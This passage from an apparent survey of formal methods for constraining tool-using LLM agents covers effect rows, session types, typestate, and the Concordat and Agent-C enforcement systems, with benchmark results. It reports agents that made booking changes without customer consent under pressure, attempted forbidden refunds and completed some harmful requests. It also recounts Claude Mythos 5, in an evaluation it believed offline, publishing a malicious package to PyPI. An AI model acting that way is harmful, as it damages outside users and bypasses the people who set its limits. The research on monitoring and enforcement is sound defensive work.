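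Tan and colleagues prove preservation and progress for the core of ETAS. They also prove that if a program has row ε and summary A, then at every point in a finite run:

```
the requests so far         are a trace in pref(A)
the operations committed    are all in ε
```

Another theorem states that the requests in every run satisfy the specification P. This follows almost directly from the design, because the formal semantics runs the monitor on every request, even after the compiler has proved that the program conforms. More usefully, the theorem also states that after such a proof, the compiler can remove the monitor without changing any successful run or letting a forbidden request through.

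The last theorem concerns handlers. Whenever a handler intercepts an operation, the request appears in the history immediately before the interception and stays there. A handler also cannot cause a commit that bypasses the monitor, the row check or the grant check.

All of this assumes complete mediation and a host that reports everything it does. Progress also requires each permitted host operation to return a result of the right type or fail. Tan and colleagues cite an incident that shows how a simulation can fail to meet these conditions. In a cybersecurity evaluation that Anthropic reported, Claude Mythos 5 had been told it was in an offline simulation, but a configuration error left the internet reachable. The model published a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, which affected outside users.

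The proofs are on paper. As a further check, the researchers wrote a separate Python model, used it to build monitors for 384 specifications, and ran each monitor on all 1,093 traces of up to six operations drawn from a vocabulary of three. All 419,712 results agreed with a direct reading of the clauses. This is good evidence that the translation from clauses to monitors is correct, but the check tests the typing rule for handlers less thoroughly.

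### How well has ETAS been tested?

Tan and colleagues wrote a coding agent called Nomo in ETAS and tested the part that chooses which files to read or search. They left its decision logic unchanged and used handlers to supply the model's replies and the tools' results. In 10 deterministic scenarios, Nomo finished normally in four and refused to continue at the expected point in the other six. The handlers dealt correctly with all 19 requests: 12 to the model, five to read a file and two to search.

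The simulation also affected the two records as intended. The host must supply the model, the file system and the console to the live version, but only the console to the simulated one. The summary still contained all three kinds of intercepted request.

Nomo's file-reading component never writes anything, so the researchers tested the approval rule on six small programs. The compiler accepted the two correct ones, an approved write and the same write in a dry run. It rejected the four faulty ones:

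| Fault | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|
| No approval request | a required earlier request is missing |
| Approval requested after the write | a required earlier request is missing |
| Simulated write under a read-only specification | the specification does not allow the request |
| Live write in a function with an empty row | the write is outside the declared row |

These tests show that the compiler implements the central idea. The strongest evidence is that it rejects the simulated write, which a check on the row would miss. The tests are very small, though, and the researchers knew the right answer to each in advance. No live model took part in the safety tests, so none tried to get around the limits. The results also don't show how often the compiler would have to keep a monitor for ordinary agent code, which determines how much checking happens before the run.

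The prototype and the formal language differ in places. Tan and colleagues note that their comparison of ETAS with other systems describes the full design, not the current implementation. For the simulated write, the formal rule can only keep a monitor, because pref always adds the empty trace, which satisfies any specification. The compiler uses a more precise analysis and rejects the program, which is better for the developer, but the soundness theorems cover the formal rule, not the compiler's analysis. The compiler does not keep a monitor for any of the six programs. The researchers tested keeping one only in the Python model, and their description of the interpreter does not mention running such monitors.

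The rest of the evaluation concerns performance. Because the compiler can determine which tools a workflow uses, it can leave the others out of the model's input. This reduced input tokens by 16.7% on 12 synthetic workflows, and by 67.8% when combined with three other reductions. In another experiment, an agent's code went through five rounds of revision while its types and specifications stayed fixed, and the compiler rechecked each version. Accuracy on 256 financial questions rose from 69.9% to 78.9%. The researchers do not report how many revisions the compiler rejected for breaking a specification, so the experiment provides little evidence about safety.

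### Proving that an agent stops

ETAS's theorems limit what an agent does in any finite run, but they don't guarantee that the run ends. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) proves such a guarantee for agent configurations, the files in which developers specify an agent's model, tools and maximum number of steps. It translates a configuration into a small typed language, where an agent limited to 20 steps becomes a loop that repeats at most 20 times.

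Liu proves that such a loop always terminates if each call to a model or tool does. Liu also proves type safety, meaning that a well-typed agent either returns a value of the right type or fails one of its declared output checks. The proof assistant Coq verified the core results, but the proofs treat model and tool calls as functions that always return, whereas real services can time out.

The step limit also gives a maximum cost. If a model call costs $0.01, 20 steps cost at most $0.20 in model calls. Liu's theorem allows for one call per step, but the tests of the bound allow for two, a model call and a tool call. A developer setting a budget should also allow for two. One research agent with a 20-step limit made 15 calls out of a possible 40.

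Liu also built a tool that looks for faults in configurations, such as a loop with no way to finish early. It reported at least one error in 94.1% of 835 configurations from GitHub. Most of these errors are not necessarily bugs, because many frameworks supply the missing parts in Python code. In a manual check of 50 reported errors, 27 (54%) were real. When the tool also analysed the accompanying Python code, its precision on that sample rose to 96%.

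λA does not limit which actions an agent takes. It treats model inputs and outputs as strings, and tools typically take and return strings too, so `lookup` and `refund` could have the same type. Liu leaves an effect system to future work, along with handlers that replace live calls with simulated ones in tests. In the sketch of that system, every tool has the same effect, `io`. An agent that looks up an order and one that pays a refund would still have the same type, so enforcing the shop's policies would require a separate label for each operation.

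## What do session types add to a list of permitted sequences?

A trace policy doesn't identify who decides between the sequences it permits. Suppose the shop includes the host's answers in its traces and allows these sequences for a refund:

```
propose ; ((approved ; (refund ⊔ 1)) ⊔ denied)
```

If the agent could produce the event `approved` itself, without an answer from anyone, its trace would still satisfy a policy that only lists permitted sequences. A session type describes the same conversation from one party's side, specifying whether that party sends or receives each message and which party makes each choice.

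*Types for Dyadic Interaction* (Honda, 1993) introduced the basic types as a preliminary study. Five years later, Honda, Vasconcelos and Kubo built a small programming language around them in *Language Primitives and Type Discipline for Structured Communication-Based Programming*. They observed that existing languages had constructs for a single exchange, such as a procedure call, but treated a longer conversation as a collection of unrelated exchanges. Their language treats the whole conversation, called a session, as one unit. A session has two parties and a private channel. *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (Honda, Yoshida and Carbone) later extended the theory to more parties.

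### One conversation, two types

A session type consists of these parts:

```
!τ . S               send a value of type τ, then continue as S
?τ . S               receive a value of type τ, then continue as S
⊕{ a : S, b : T }    choose a or b, send the choice, continue as S or T
&{ a : S, b : T }    receive a choice of a or b, continue as S or T
end                  no more messages
```

An ordinary tool call is a very short session, `!Arguments . ?Result . end`. A refund has more steps. The agent proposes it, and the host approves or denies it. If the host approves, the agent may go ahead with the refund or cancel it, but if the host denies it, the agent must stop.

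```
Agent = !Proposal . &{ approved : ⊕{ refund : ?Receipt . end,
                                     cancel : end },
                       denied   : end }
```

A `Proposal` contains an order number and an amount. The later choice `refund` carries no amount, so the agent cannot get approval for $40 and then request $4,000. But the type does not guarantee that the host pays the amount in the proposal.

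The host's type is the dual of the agent's. To derive it, we swap sending with receiving and making a choice with accepting one:

```
agent's end                 host's end
!Proposal                   ?Proposal
&{ approved, denied }       ⊕{ approved, denied }
⊕{ refund, cancel }         &{ refund, cancel }
?Receipt                    !Receipt
end                         end
```

Putting the parts back together gives:

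```
Host  = ?Proposal . ⊕{ approved : &{ refund : !Receipt . end,
                                     cancel : end },
                       denied   : end }
```

Taking the dual again restores the agent's type. Some languages also give the two parties different roles in closing a channel. *The types of dyadic interaction* (Costa, Mordido and colleagues, 2026) describes FreeST, a current research language in which one party closes the channel and the other waits for it to close.

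### Who makes each choice?

The type-checker compares a program with the type of its channel. Here are Honda and colleagues' main rules in simplified form. The judgment `P ▷ c : S` means that program P uses its channel end c as type S requires.

```
send      v : τ      P ▷ c : S
          ──────────────────────
          c!v ; P ▷ c : !τ . S

receive   P ▷ c : S, given x : τ
          ──────────────────────
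          c?x ; P ▷ c : ?τ . S

select    P ▷ c : S
          ─────────────────────────────────────
          select a on c ; P ▷ c : ⊕{ a : S, b : T }

offer     P ▷ c : S      Q ▷ c : T
          ─────────────────────────────────────────────
          offer on c { a → P, b → Q } ▷ c : &{ a : S, b : T }
```

To select, a program needs code for the label it chooses. To offer, it needs code for every label the other party might choose. This program has the type `Agent`:

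```
c!proposal ;
offer on c {
  approved → select refund on c ; c?receipt ; stop
  denied   → stop
}
```

If the agent's code skips the answer and runs `c!proposal ; select refund on c`, the checker rejects it, because after the proposal the type of `c` starts with `&`, which only an `offer` can match. The code that selects `refund` has to be inside the `approved` branch, which runs only when the host sends `approved`. Session types therefore rule out a program that asks for approval and ignores the answer, which ETAS's `approve >> write` accepted.

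The `offer` rule also requires the programmer to handle refusals. In Honda and colleagues' cash machine example, a customer asks to withdraw money and the machine consults the bank. The bank chooses between `success` and `failure`, and the machine then sends the customer `dispense` or `overdraft`. A customer program without code for `overdraft` would not type-check.

In the shop, ordinary workflow code could hold the endpoint `c`. The language model would write the proposal and, after an approval, pick `refund` or `cancel`, but it could not pick `approved`. However, the type does not constrain how the host decides whether to approve, so a host that approved every proposal without consulting the customer would still have the right type.

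### One approval pays for one refund

The type of a channel end changes as the program uses it. Once the agent has its receipt, `c` has the type `end`, and the checker rejects a second `select refund on c`. An agent might try to get around this by copying the endpoint after an approval:

```
approved → let d = c in
           select refund on c ; c?r₁ ;
           select refund on d ; d?r₂ ; stop
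```

A checker that tracked `c` and `d` separately would accept this, because each is used to request only one refund. A host that followed its own type would end the session after the first request, leaving the agent waiting forever for the second receipt. But if the host's programmer had also copied the host's end, with a separate worker answering each request, the shop would pay twice for one approval.

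Session types prevent this by treating endpoints as linear, so a program can neither copy nor discard them. After `let d = c`, only `d` is usable, and the line that selects on `c` fails the check. Honda and colleagues' checker requires any channel shared by two programs running side by side to have dual types at its two ends. It then marks the channel as complete, so no third program can join. A program can pass its endpoint to another but cannot use it afterwards.

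`Agent` needs `cancel` because of the ban on discarding. A program may stop only when all its sessions have ended, so if `refund` were the only choice after an approval, an agent that changed its plans would have no valid way to finish.

Linear endpoints also suit `settleAll`, which requests approval for every order before it pays any refunds. It can open a channel for each order and keep the approved endpoints until it pays. It needs no counter, because each approved endpoint permits one refund.

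### When will the other party reply?

A session type puts obligations on both parties. The host must send a verdict after a proposal and a receipt after `refund`, and the agent cannot leave the host waiting after an approval. Schneider's monitors could not impose these obligations, but a type-checker can, by requiring the relevant code in both programs.

Code that is present may still never run. Honda and colleagues' main theorem states that a well-typed program never reaches a communication error, which is a mismatch between two parties or a third party on the same channel. The theorem does not exclude deadlock. Suppose the agent and the host share two channels, `c` and `d`:

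```
agent   c?x ; d!1 ; stop
host    d?y ; c!2 ; stop
```

The types are dual on each channel, but the agent and host deadlock because the agent waits for the host on `c` while the host waits for the agent on `d`. Honda's 1993 paper establishes freedom from deadlock for only a subset of programs. One later approach, used by Zhang, Simkin and colleagues (2025), bases the type system on linear logic. Their rule for starting a new program gives it exactly one channel in common with the existing program, so the two cannot block each other in this way.

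For one refund session on its own, the types guarantee that the conversation finishes under these conditions:

- Both programs are well-typed, with dual types, and keep running until the session ends.
- Each program's work between messages finishes. A call to a language model that never returned would leave the host waiting.
- The network delivers every message.
- Neither party waits for an event outside the session that depends on the other party.

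A session that can repeat needs a further condition, because two well-typed programs may exchange messages forever.

Session type theory has needed repairs because some published systems did not satisfy their basic safety theorems. After researchers noticed this, Vasconcelos and Yoshida (2006) supplied the proofs that Honda and colleagues had left out of their 1998 paper, *Language Primitives and Type Discipline for Structured Communication-Based Programming*, in a report with the same title. The original system did satisfy its theorems, but the failures in other systems are a good reason to check such proofs by machine.

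### Replacing an agent safely

Developers will want to replace the agent without rewriting the host. Here are two candidates, each of which adds one label to the original type:

```
Patient  = !Proposal . &{ approved : ⊕{ refund : ?Receipt . end,

cancel : end },
                          denied   : end,
                          later    : end }

Generous = !Proposal . &{ approved : ⊕{ refund   : ?Receipt . end,

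cancel   : end,

giftCard : ?Receipt . end },
                          denied   : end }
```

`Patient` is a safe replacement because its extra code handles the reply `later`, which the present host never sends. `Generous` is unsafe because it may choose `giftCard`, which the host has no code to handle. Removing labels has the opposite effect, so an agent that always cancels after an approval is a safe replacement, but one with no code for `denied` is not.

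In *Subtyping for session types in the pi calculus* (2005), Gay and Hole defined a subtype relation for making these judgments, proved that well-typed programs remain free of communication errors, and showed how to turn the rules into a practical checking algorithm. Horne and Padovani's *A logical account of subtyping for session types* (2023) describes the two safe directions as a more accommodating server and a less demanding client.

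Researchers define session subtyping in two opposite directions. Gay explains the difference in *Subtyping Supports Safe Session Substitution* with a server that adds integers and tests whether they are equal. A new version also multiplies, and its equality test accepts decimal numbers. Old clients still work with the new version because they never request multiplication and their integers are valid decimals. Gay and Hole make the old server's type a subtype of the new server's type, but other researchers do the reverse.

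Both definitions are right because they describe replacing different things. Gay and Hole compare channels. A program written for a channel with more possible requests can safely receive a channel with fewer. The other definition compares programs, and under it the new server can replace the old one. In the shop, `Agent` is therefore a subtype of `Patient` if we are passing channels, and `Patient` is a subtype of `Agent` if we are replacing one agent with another.

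Effect rows have a similar rule for requests but none for replies, because a row doesn't record replies. Neither kind of subtyping depends on whether the new agent makes good decisions, so an agent that proposed a refund for every complaint could have the same type as the old one.

### The same idea for objects

Typestate applies a similar discipline to the many programs that call methods on objects instead of sending messages over channels. Strom and Yemini (1986), in *Typestate*, distinguish an object's type, which determines the operations a program may ever perform on it, from its typestate, which determines which of those operations are allowed in a particular context. The compiler tracks the typestate through the program and reports sequences that are grammatically correct but have no defined meaning, such as reading a variable before giving it a value.

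A refund object could have this typestate:

| State | Method | Result | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| new | `propose` | approved | approved |
| new | `propose` | denied | closed |
| approved | `refund` | receipt | closed |
| approved | `cancel` | none | closed |

No method is available in the state `closed`. The table matches the session type closely, with several methods available when the agent has a choice. When the host chooses, the method returns a result that the program has to examine before the checker can determine the next state. Plain typestate allows only one next state for each method, so it would be too coarse for `propose`.

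Copies cause the same problem here as they do for channels. If two variables refer to one approved refund object and the program calls `refund` through the first, a checker that tracks the variables separately will still treat the second as approved. Designers of typestate systems had to address this from the beginning. Strom's *Mechanisms for Compile-Time Enforcement of Security* describes a secure programming language from IBM that included typestate checking and did not give programmers direct control of features such as pointer variables, which let two names refer to the same data.

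### Turning effects into a conversation

Effect systems and session types grew out of different problems, but they overlap. Orchard and Yoshida (2016), in *Using session types as an effect system*, translate a small language with effects into programs that communicate over channels. The effects are reads and writes of a single memory cell. Suppose the shop uses the cell to count refunds, and the agent's workflow adds one to it:

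```
let n = get in put(n + 1)
```

The effect system records operations in a list, which preserves their order. This program has the effect `[get Nat, put Nat]`, where `Nat` is the type of whole numbers.

The translation begins by replacing the memory cell with a program. `Store(x, c)` holds the value x and answers requests on its end of the channel c:

```
Store(x, c) = offer on c {
  get  → c!x ; Store(x, c)
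  put  → c?y ; Store(y, c)
  stop → stop
}
```

After `get`, it sends the value and starts again with the same value. After `put`, it receives a new value and starts again with that. Its session type repeats, which we write with μ:

```
μα . &{ get : !Nat . α,  put : ?Nat . α,  stop : end }
```

The workflow now sends messages instead of accessing memory. A read selects `get` and receives a number, and a write selects `put` and sends one. Orchard and Yoshida translate each effect list into a session type accordingly, one operation at a time:

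```
[]                  becomes   end
get Nat, then F     becomes   ⊕{ get : ?Nat . (translation of F) }
put Nat, then F     becomes   ⊕{ put : !Nat . (translation of F) }
```

For the refund counter, this gives

```
⊕{ get : ?Nat . ⊕{ put : !Nat . end } }
```

The session type contains the same information as the effect list, and we can translate it back into that list. The workflow's type lists only the label it selects at each point, while the store's type offers three. Subtyping on choices makes the two types compatible despite this difference.

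The translation must also keep the operations in order. It turns the two halves of `let n = M in N` into programs that run side by side, with M sending its result to N over a separate channel. They must not both use the store at once, so M receives the store's endpoint first, performs its operations and then passes the endpoint to N. By then, only N's operations are left in the endpoint's type. In the example, M performs the `get` and N receives an endpoint of type `⊕{ put : !Nat . end }`. Because endpoints are linear, M cannot keep a copy and write to the store later.

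Orchard and Yoshida prove that if two programs are equal under the small language's laws, their translations behave the same way. One of these laws allows a computation with no effects to swap places with one that has them, so a compiler can safely run the two in parallel. They also used the proof assistant Agda to check that the translation preserves types and effects.

The small language lacks much of what agents' programs need. It has one memory cell and no functions, conditionals or loops, so it cannot express `settle`. Orchard and Yoshida sketch a translation for functions with latent effects, but leave the details to later work, along with multiple cells and effects that over-approximate. The translation also turns an empty effect list into `end`, but never sends the `stop` message that the store must receive to finish.

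Concurrency is harder to handle, because ordinary session types reject a program if two parts of it update the cell at the same time, since both need the same linear endpoint. Orchard and Yoshida can allow such a program by opening a short session for each read or write. Each operation then finishes without interruption, but the channel's type lists only `get` and `put` as possibilities and doesn't record which ones happen or in what order. Two simultaneous updates to the refund counter could both read 5 and both write 6, losing one refund from the count.

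Orchard and Yoshida also suggest that a translation from sessions to effects should be possible. Their follow-up paper, *Effects as Sessions, Sessions as Effects*, covers much of this further work and treats both directions of translation.

### When nobody has type-checked the agent

All these guarantees require both programs to be well typed. In many agents, a language model writes the messages, so there is no source code to check against a session type. *Gradual typing* is one established way to combine checked and unchecked code, usually with run-time checks where they meet. *Gradual Session Types* (2018) presents the first system to extend it to sessions. But we first need to define what it means for an unchecked component to follow a protocol.

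Zhang and colleagues define this by behaviour. They describe a component as a set of states and the steps between them, where each step sends a message, receives one or happens internally. The component could be a program in any language or a physical device such as a sensor. In simplified form, and after any internal steps, a component conforms to a type if it meets these conditions:

```
end                  it can send a closing signal and finish
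&{ a : S, b : T }    it can receive a and then conform to S, and
                     it can receive b and then conform to T
⊕{ a : S, b : T }    it can send a and then conform to S, or
                     it can send b and then conform to T
```

Further conditions cover components that send and receive channels. This definition is a logical relation, which means it describes the behaviour a type requires by working through the type's structure.

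The refund agent fits this scheme if we consider only the steps after the proposal and leave out the receipt. Its type is then `&{ approved : ⊕{ refund : end, cancel : end }, denied : end }`. To conform, the agent must be able to receive `approved`, send either `refund` or `cancel`, and close. It must also be able to receive `denied` and close. The same requirements apply whether the agent is a Scala program or a circuit.

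Zhang and colleagues show two ways to establish conformance. One is to write out an individual component's steps and prove that they meet the definition, as they do for a four-state device that receives a true-or-false signal, sends back the opposite and closes. The other is to prove that every well-typed program in a language conforms, so that checking a program only requires running the type-checker. They prove this for a small session-typed language. Components shown to conform in either way can then work together. They verified the results in the proof assistant Coq.

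The definition requires a correct step to be possible, but it doesn't forbid incorrect ones. An agent that usually closes the session after `denied` but sometimes sends `refund` still conforms, because it can close. A language model may respond differently each time, so a useful definition would also have to require that the type allows every message the model could send. The paper's protocol types also don't include repetition, so they cannot describe a session in which an agent makes any number of proposals.

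Even with a stricter definition, someone would have to describe every step the component might take. That is easy for a device with four states, but nobody can do it for a language model that may produce any text. A more practical design would put a small program between the model and the channel to pass on only the messages that the session type allows at that point. The proof could then cover that program's few states and treat the model's text as arbitrary input. The program could block a `refund` after a denial, but if the model produced no valid message, it would also need a fallback, such as choosing `cancel` on the model's behalf.

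## How can a protocol be enforced on a model that cannot be type-checked?

A small checked program between the model and its tools must still control a model that may request anything. Before the model's turn, the program can withhold every tool that is illegal in the current state. While the model is writing a call, the program can constrain its text. After the model has chosen a call, the program can refuse to pass it on.

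Refusing calls that break the protocol requires the least from the model's provider. The host already reads each call before carrying it out, so it only needs a way to return an error instead of a result.

Withholding tools requires an interface that accepts a new tool list on every turn. The host should also be able to switch off parallel calls, where a model requests several operations in one reply. If the shop allows one refund per confirmation and the model sends two `refund` calls together, it has chosen both from a list that was correct only for the first. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a library that switches off parallel calls through settings in Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces.

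Constraining the text a model writes requires the most access to the model. A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and gives each possible next token a probability. A program that constrains the text needs all those probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has them, but commercial providers do not expose them for the whole vocabulary (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*).

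### A protocol derived from a class

Concordat is a Python library that applies typestate to agents. It mainly withholds tools, with refusal as a fallback, because a model can still name a tool that is missing from its list. A developer writes the agent as a class whose methods are its tools, and labels each method with the state in which it is legal and the states it can lead to. The library assembles the labels into a protocol. Sikaroudi's sample refund agent has this one:

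```
state               action             next state
start               verify_identity    verified or denied
verified            propose_refund     awaiting_approval
awaiting_approval   approve_refund     refunded or denied
refunded, denied    none               (final)
```

Formally, a protocol consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a start state, a set of final states and a transition relation δ, where δ(s, a) is the set of states that action a may lead to from state s. Here δ(start, verify_identity) is {verified, denied}, and the method's true-or-false result determines which state comes next.

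The library checks five conditions when the developer defines the class:

- The protocol has at least one final state.
- Final states allow no actions.
- Every permitted action has at least one next state.
- Some path leads from the start to every state.
- Some path leads from every state to a final one.

The last condition rules out dead ends, but it does not guarantee that a run finishes. A model could loop forever, and the refund agent stays in `awaiting_approval` until someone answers.

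Only a person can perform the step `approve_refund`. The model can request it, which produces a question such as whether to refund $40. The application supplies a function that sends the question to the approver and returns the decision, and each answer has its own transition. As in the session type for refunds, the model cannot choose `approved` itself.

Withholding a tool can lead a model to treat that tool's earlier results as unreliable, as happened with one result in Concordat's first live run. Sikaroudi then added a note to the system prompt explaining that tools appear step by step, and made each tool result end with a list of the actions now allowed.

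### Can a subclass skip the approval?

Programmers often extend a class by writing a subclass, which inherits the original's methods and adds its own. A company could have one team write a compliant refund agent and let other teams extend it, but an extension might add a shortcut. In Sikaroudi's example, `FastRefundAgent` adds a method, `instant_refund`, that leads straight to `refunded`.

Concordat accepts a subclass if each of its runs, ignoring the new actions, is a sequence that the parent allows. Whenever the subclass enters one of the parent's states, the parent must also be able to be in that state at that point. The subclass cannot add final states or turn a human step into an ordinary one.

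To test this, the library explores the subclass's protocol while keeping a set K of the states the parent could be in. An inherited action moves K along the parent's transitions, and a new action leaves K unchanged. If an inherited action leaves K empty, the parent does not allow it there. If the subclass enters a parent state that is not in K, it has taken a forbidden route. For the instant refund, the search is short:

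```
subclass is in start           K = {start}
instant_refund is new          K = {start}
subclass enters refunded       refunded is not in K: reject
```

The error message gives the path the subclass took and the three steps by which the parent reaches `refunded`.

A harmless extension passes. Suppose a team adds `note_reason`, which leads from `verified` to a new state, `noted`, and makes `propose_refund` legal there:

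```
verify_identity    subclass in verified            K = {verified}
note_reason        subclass in noted               K = {verified}
propose_refund     subclass in awaiting_approval   K = {awaiting_approval}
```

However, the check compares the names of states and actions, not what the methods' code does. Suppose `instant_refund` paid the customer and left the session in `start`. K would still be {start}, the subclass would be in `start`, and the definition would accept it, although the agent could now pay anyone before checking their identity. An effect system would reveal the payment, because the method's row would contain `refund` whatever state the method led to. The check is also weaker than session subtyping, because it lets a subclass drop choices that the parent offers.

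### A customer who won't say yes

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and obtain an explicit yes before making it. The standard agent has this rule in its prompt and all the tools at every turn. For the Concordat agent, a two-state protocol controls the tools:

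```
chatting     look up information
confirmed    look up information, change bookings
```

A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the session to `confirmed`, and any other message moves it back to `chatting`.

With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule, and with Claude Haiku 5.5 each passed 44 of the 50 tasks. Sikaroudi then told the simulated customers to be in a hurry. The first time the agent asked for confirmation of a change, they would push back without saying yes, and they would agree only if it asked again. The results under this pressure were:

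| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The Haiku figures pool three runs of the benchmark. Neither difference in tasks passed is statistically significant (p = 0.17 for Haiku and 0.80 for gpt-4.1). Nearly all of the effect came from withholding. In the first Haiku pressure run, the model tried only once to make a change before getting a yes, and the library blocked it.

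The benchmark's own score missed most of the violations. In the same run, the standard agent made changes without the customer's confirmation in 13 tasks, and 8 of those tasks still earned full reward because the database ended up as expected.

The protocol and the measurement use the same keyword test, so Concordat's result of zero violations is weaker evidence than it seems. The standard agent's violations and the modest drawback of preventing them are more informative. Sikaroudi read the customer messages behind 49 of the flagged changes. In 47, the customer had pushed back or said something unrelated, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead".

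The test is also a crude measure of consent, since it would accept "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use. The session also stays in `confirmed` until the customer's next message, so one yes can cover several changes, including changes the agent never described. The protocol therefore does not enforce the shop's one-each policy.

The main drawback was how the model behaved when it could not act. The Concordat agent failed 13 Haiku runs that the standard agent passed. In 11 of these, the customer kept pushing back and the Concordat agent eventually handed the conversation to a person. Sikaroudi added three sentences to the prompt telling the agent to restate the change and ask again. With gpt-4.1, the Concordat agent then transferred 7 customers and the standard agent 11. But the prompt and the model changed together, so the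 experiment cannot show how much the new sentences helped.

The evidence comes from one domain, two models and a pressure scenario that Sikaroudi wrote, and real customers may push back in other ways. Still, the experiment shows convincingly that a model can follow a rule in its prompt with polite customers but break it with impatient ones.

### Rules that compare one call with another

In Concordat's sample agent, `propose_refund` and `approve_refund` each take an amount, and nothing in the protocol requires the two amounts to match. A finite set of states cannot represent every possible amount. Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, instead checks rules against the full trace, including each call's arguments and result.

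Its rule language has five basic predicates:

```
forall    every call to a tool meets a condition
exists    some call to a tool meets a condition
before    every call to one tool needs an earlier call to another
after     every call to one tool needs a later call to another
seq       a call to one tool and a later call to another both occur
```

Rules can combine these with *and*, *or* and *not*. Suppose the shop's `confirm` takes an order number and an amount. The shop could then write:

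```
before( refund(order = a, amount = m), True,
        f : confirm(order = b, amount = n),
        a == b && m == n && output(f) == "yes" )
```

`True` means that the rule covers every refund, and replacing it with `m > 100` would limit the rule to refunds above 100. The rule translates into first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some": for every time t at which the agent calls `refund`, there must be some earlier time t′ at which it called `confirm` with the same order and amount and received a yes. This connects the refund to the customer's answer, which ETAS's `approve >> write` did not do.

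Two refunds of one order could still rely on the same confirmation. A second rule can prevent that by forbidding any sequence of two refunds for one order:

```
not seq( refund(order = a), True, refund(order = b), a == b )
```

Together, these rules give each refund its own confirmation, though they also forbid a legitimate second refund on an order with two damaged items.

Some rules depend on facts that are not in the trace. τ-bench's shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt, but when a customer insisted that a credit card purchase be refunded to PayPal, it attempted the refund. Agent-C can look up the original method through a read-only function that the tools' developers supply. With that check, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

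Before releasing a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and gives the trace and the rules to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions about things like numbers and text can all be true together. Z3 checks whether the run, extended by this call, could still continue in a way that obeys every rule. Agent-C releases the call if Z3 finds that the run could, and rejects it if Z3 finds otherwise or reaches its two-minute limit without an answer.

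An `after` rule can require an email after every refund. The solver permits the refund because the email may still follow. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end-of-run event and calls the solver again. If the email is missing, the run ends with an error status. Agent-C can therefore detect the missing email, but like the monitors that Schneider studied, it cannot make the agent send it.

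Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace has obeyed the rules so far, it will still obey them after any call Agent-C releases, and that every run that ends normally obeys all the rules. The proofs assume that nothing else changes the tools' data during the run. If another employee edits an order between the check and the refund, the check may be out of date.

### Steering the model as it writes

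Agent-C guides an open-weight model through a fixed format for tool calls, first the tool's name and then each argument. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool needs a number, Agent-C deletes only that argument and has the model write it again. The solver then checks the completed call. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C goes back to the tool's name and makes the rejected choice less likely on the next attempt.

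The solver therefore checks whole calls, not individual tokens, but still does so before the call leaves the generator. With a commercial model, Agent-C cannot go back to a particular token, so it discards the whole reply and prompts again. In practice, this is refusal with automatic retries. If every attempt fails, Agent-C records an error that the model can read on its next turn.

Both versions enforce the same rules, but going back to rewrite part of a call uses fewer output tokens than prompting the model again. Kamath and colleagues tested both on τ-bench's retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The version that goes back used an average of 359 output tokens per use of the model, compared with 600 for the version that prompts again. It also completed more tasks, 42.1% compared with 36.5%.

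The main experiments measured conformance, the share of runs that obeyed the policy, and utility, the share that obeyed it and also completed the task. These are the results for ordinary customers:

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
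| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Conformance with Agent-C was 100% throughout, as the design guarantees. Part of the gain in utility follows from how utility is defined, because an agent that completes a task but breaks the policy scores nothing. The unguarded Qwen3-32B could not have scored above 37.7% on the retail tasks, however many it completed. With Agent-C, the model scored well above that limit, so the feedback must have helped it finish tasks properly. AgentSpec, a competing system that applies rules triggered by events, had slightly higher utility than Agent-C in one case, reaching 38.7% with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks.

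Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as details of another person's order. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful action in 29.4% of the retail tasks and 11.8% of the airline tasks. With Agent-C, no model completed any of the harmful actions. However, checking takes time. Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds on ordinary tasks with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

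Agent-C relies on the model to report the customer's consent, which is a weakness. The researchers added a tool called `action_confirmed` that only records the customer's approval in the trace, and the model decides when to call it. Unless a rule ties the record to the customer's actual words, the trace shows only that the model reported an approval. Concordat's keyword test is crude, but it checks the customer's message directly.

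### Policies about data and time

Agent-C compares the order of calls but not the time between them. The shop might want a confirmation to expire after a day, or to allow no more than three refunds an hour. Metric first-order temporal logic can express such rules. It can refer to arbitrary values, to earlier events and to the time that has passed since them. In this logic, two kinds of violation look like this:

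```
unknown payee    transfer(p) and not once known_payee(p)
stale consent    export(o) and not once[0, 24 hours] consent(o)
```

`once` means "at some earlier point", and the brackets limit how long ago that point can be. A finite-state protocol cannot express the first rule for an unlimited number of possible payees, because it would need to record which ones the agent had seen. It cannot express the second unless something outside the protocol supplies the time.

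Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, divide agent policies into four classes:

- Action-local policies judge the current call alone, such as a ban on refunds over $100.
- Relational history-dependent policies compare the call with earlier data, as in the unknown-payee rule.
- Metric history-dependent policies also limit how old the earlier event can be.
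- Content-semantic policies depend on what a text means, such as a ban on promising compensation in an email. The logic cannot judge these.

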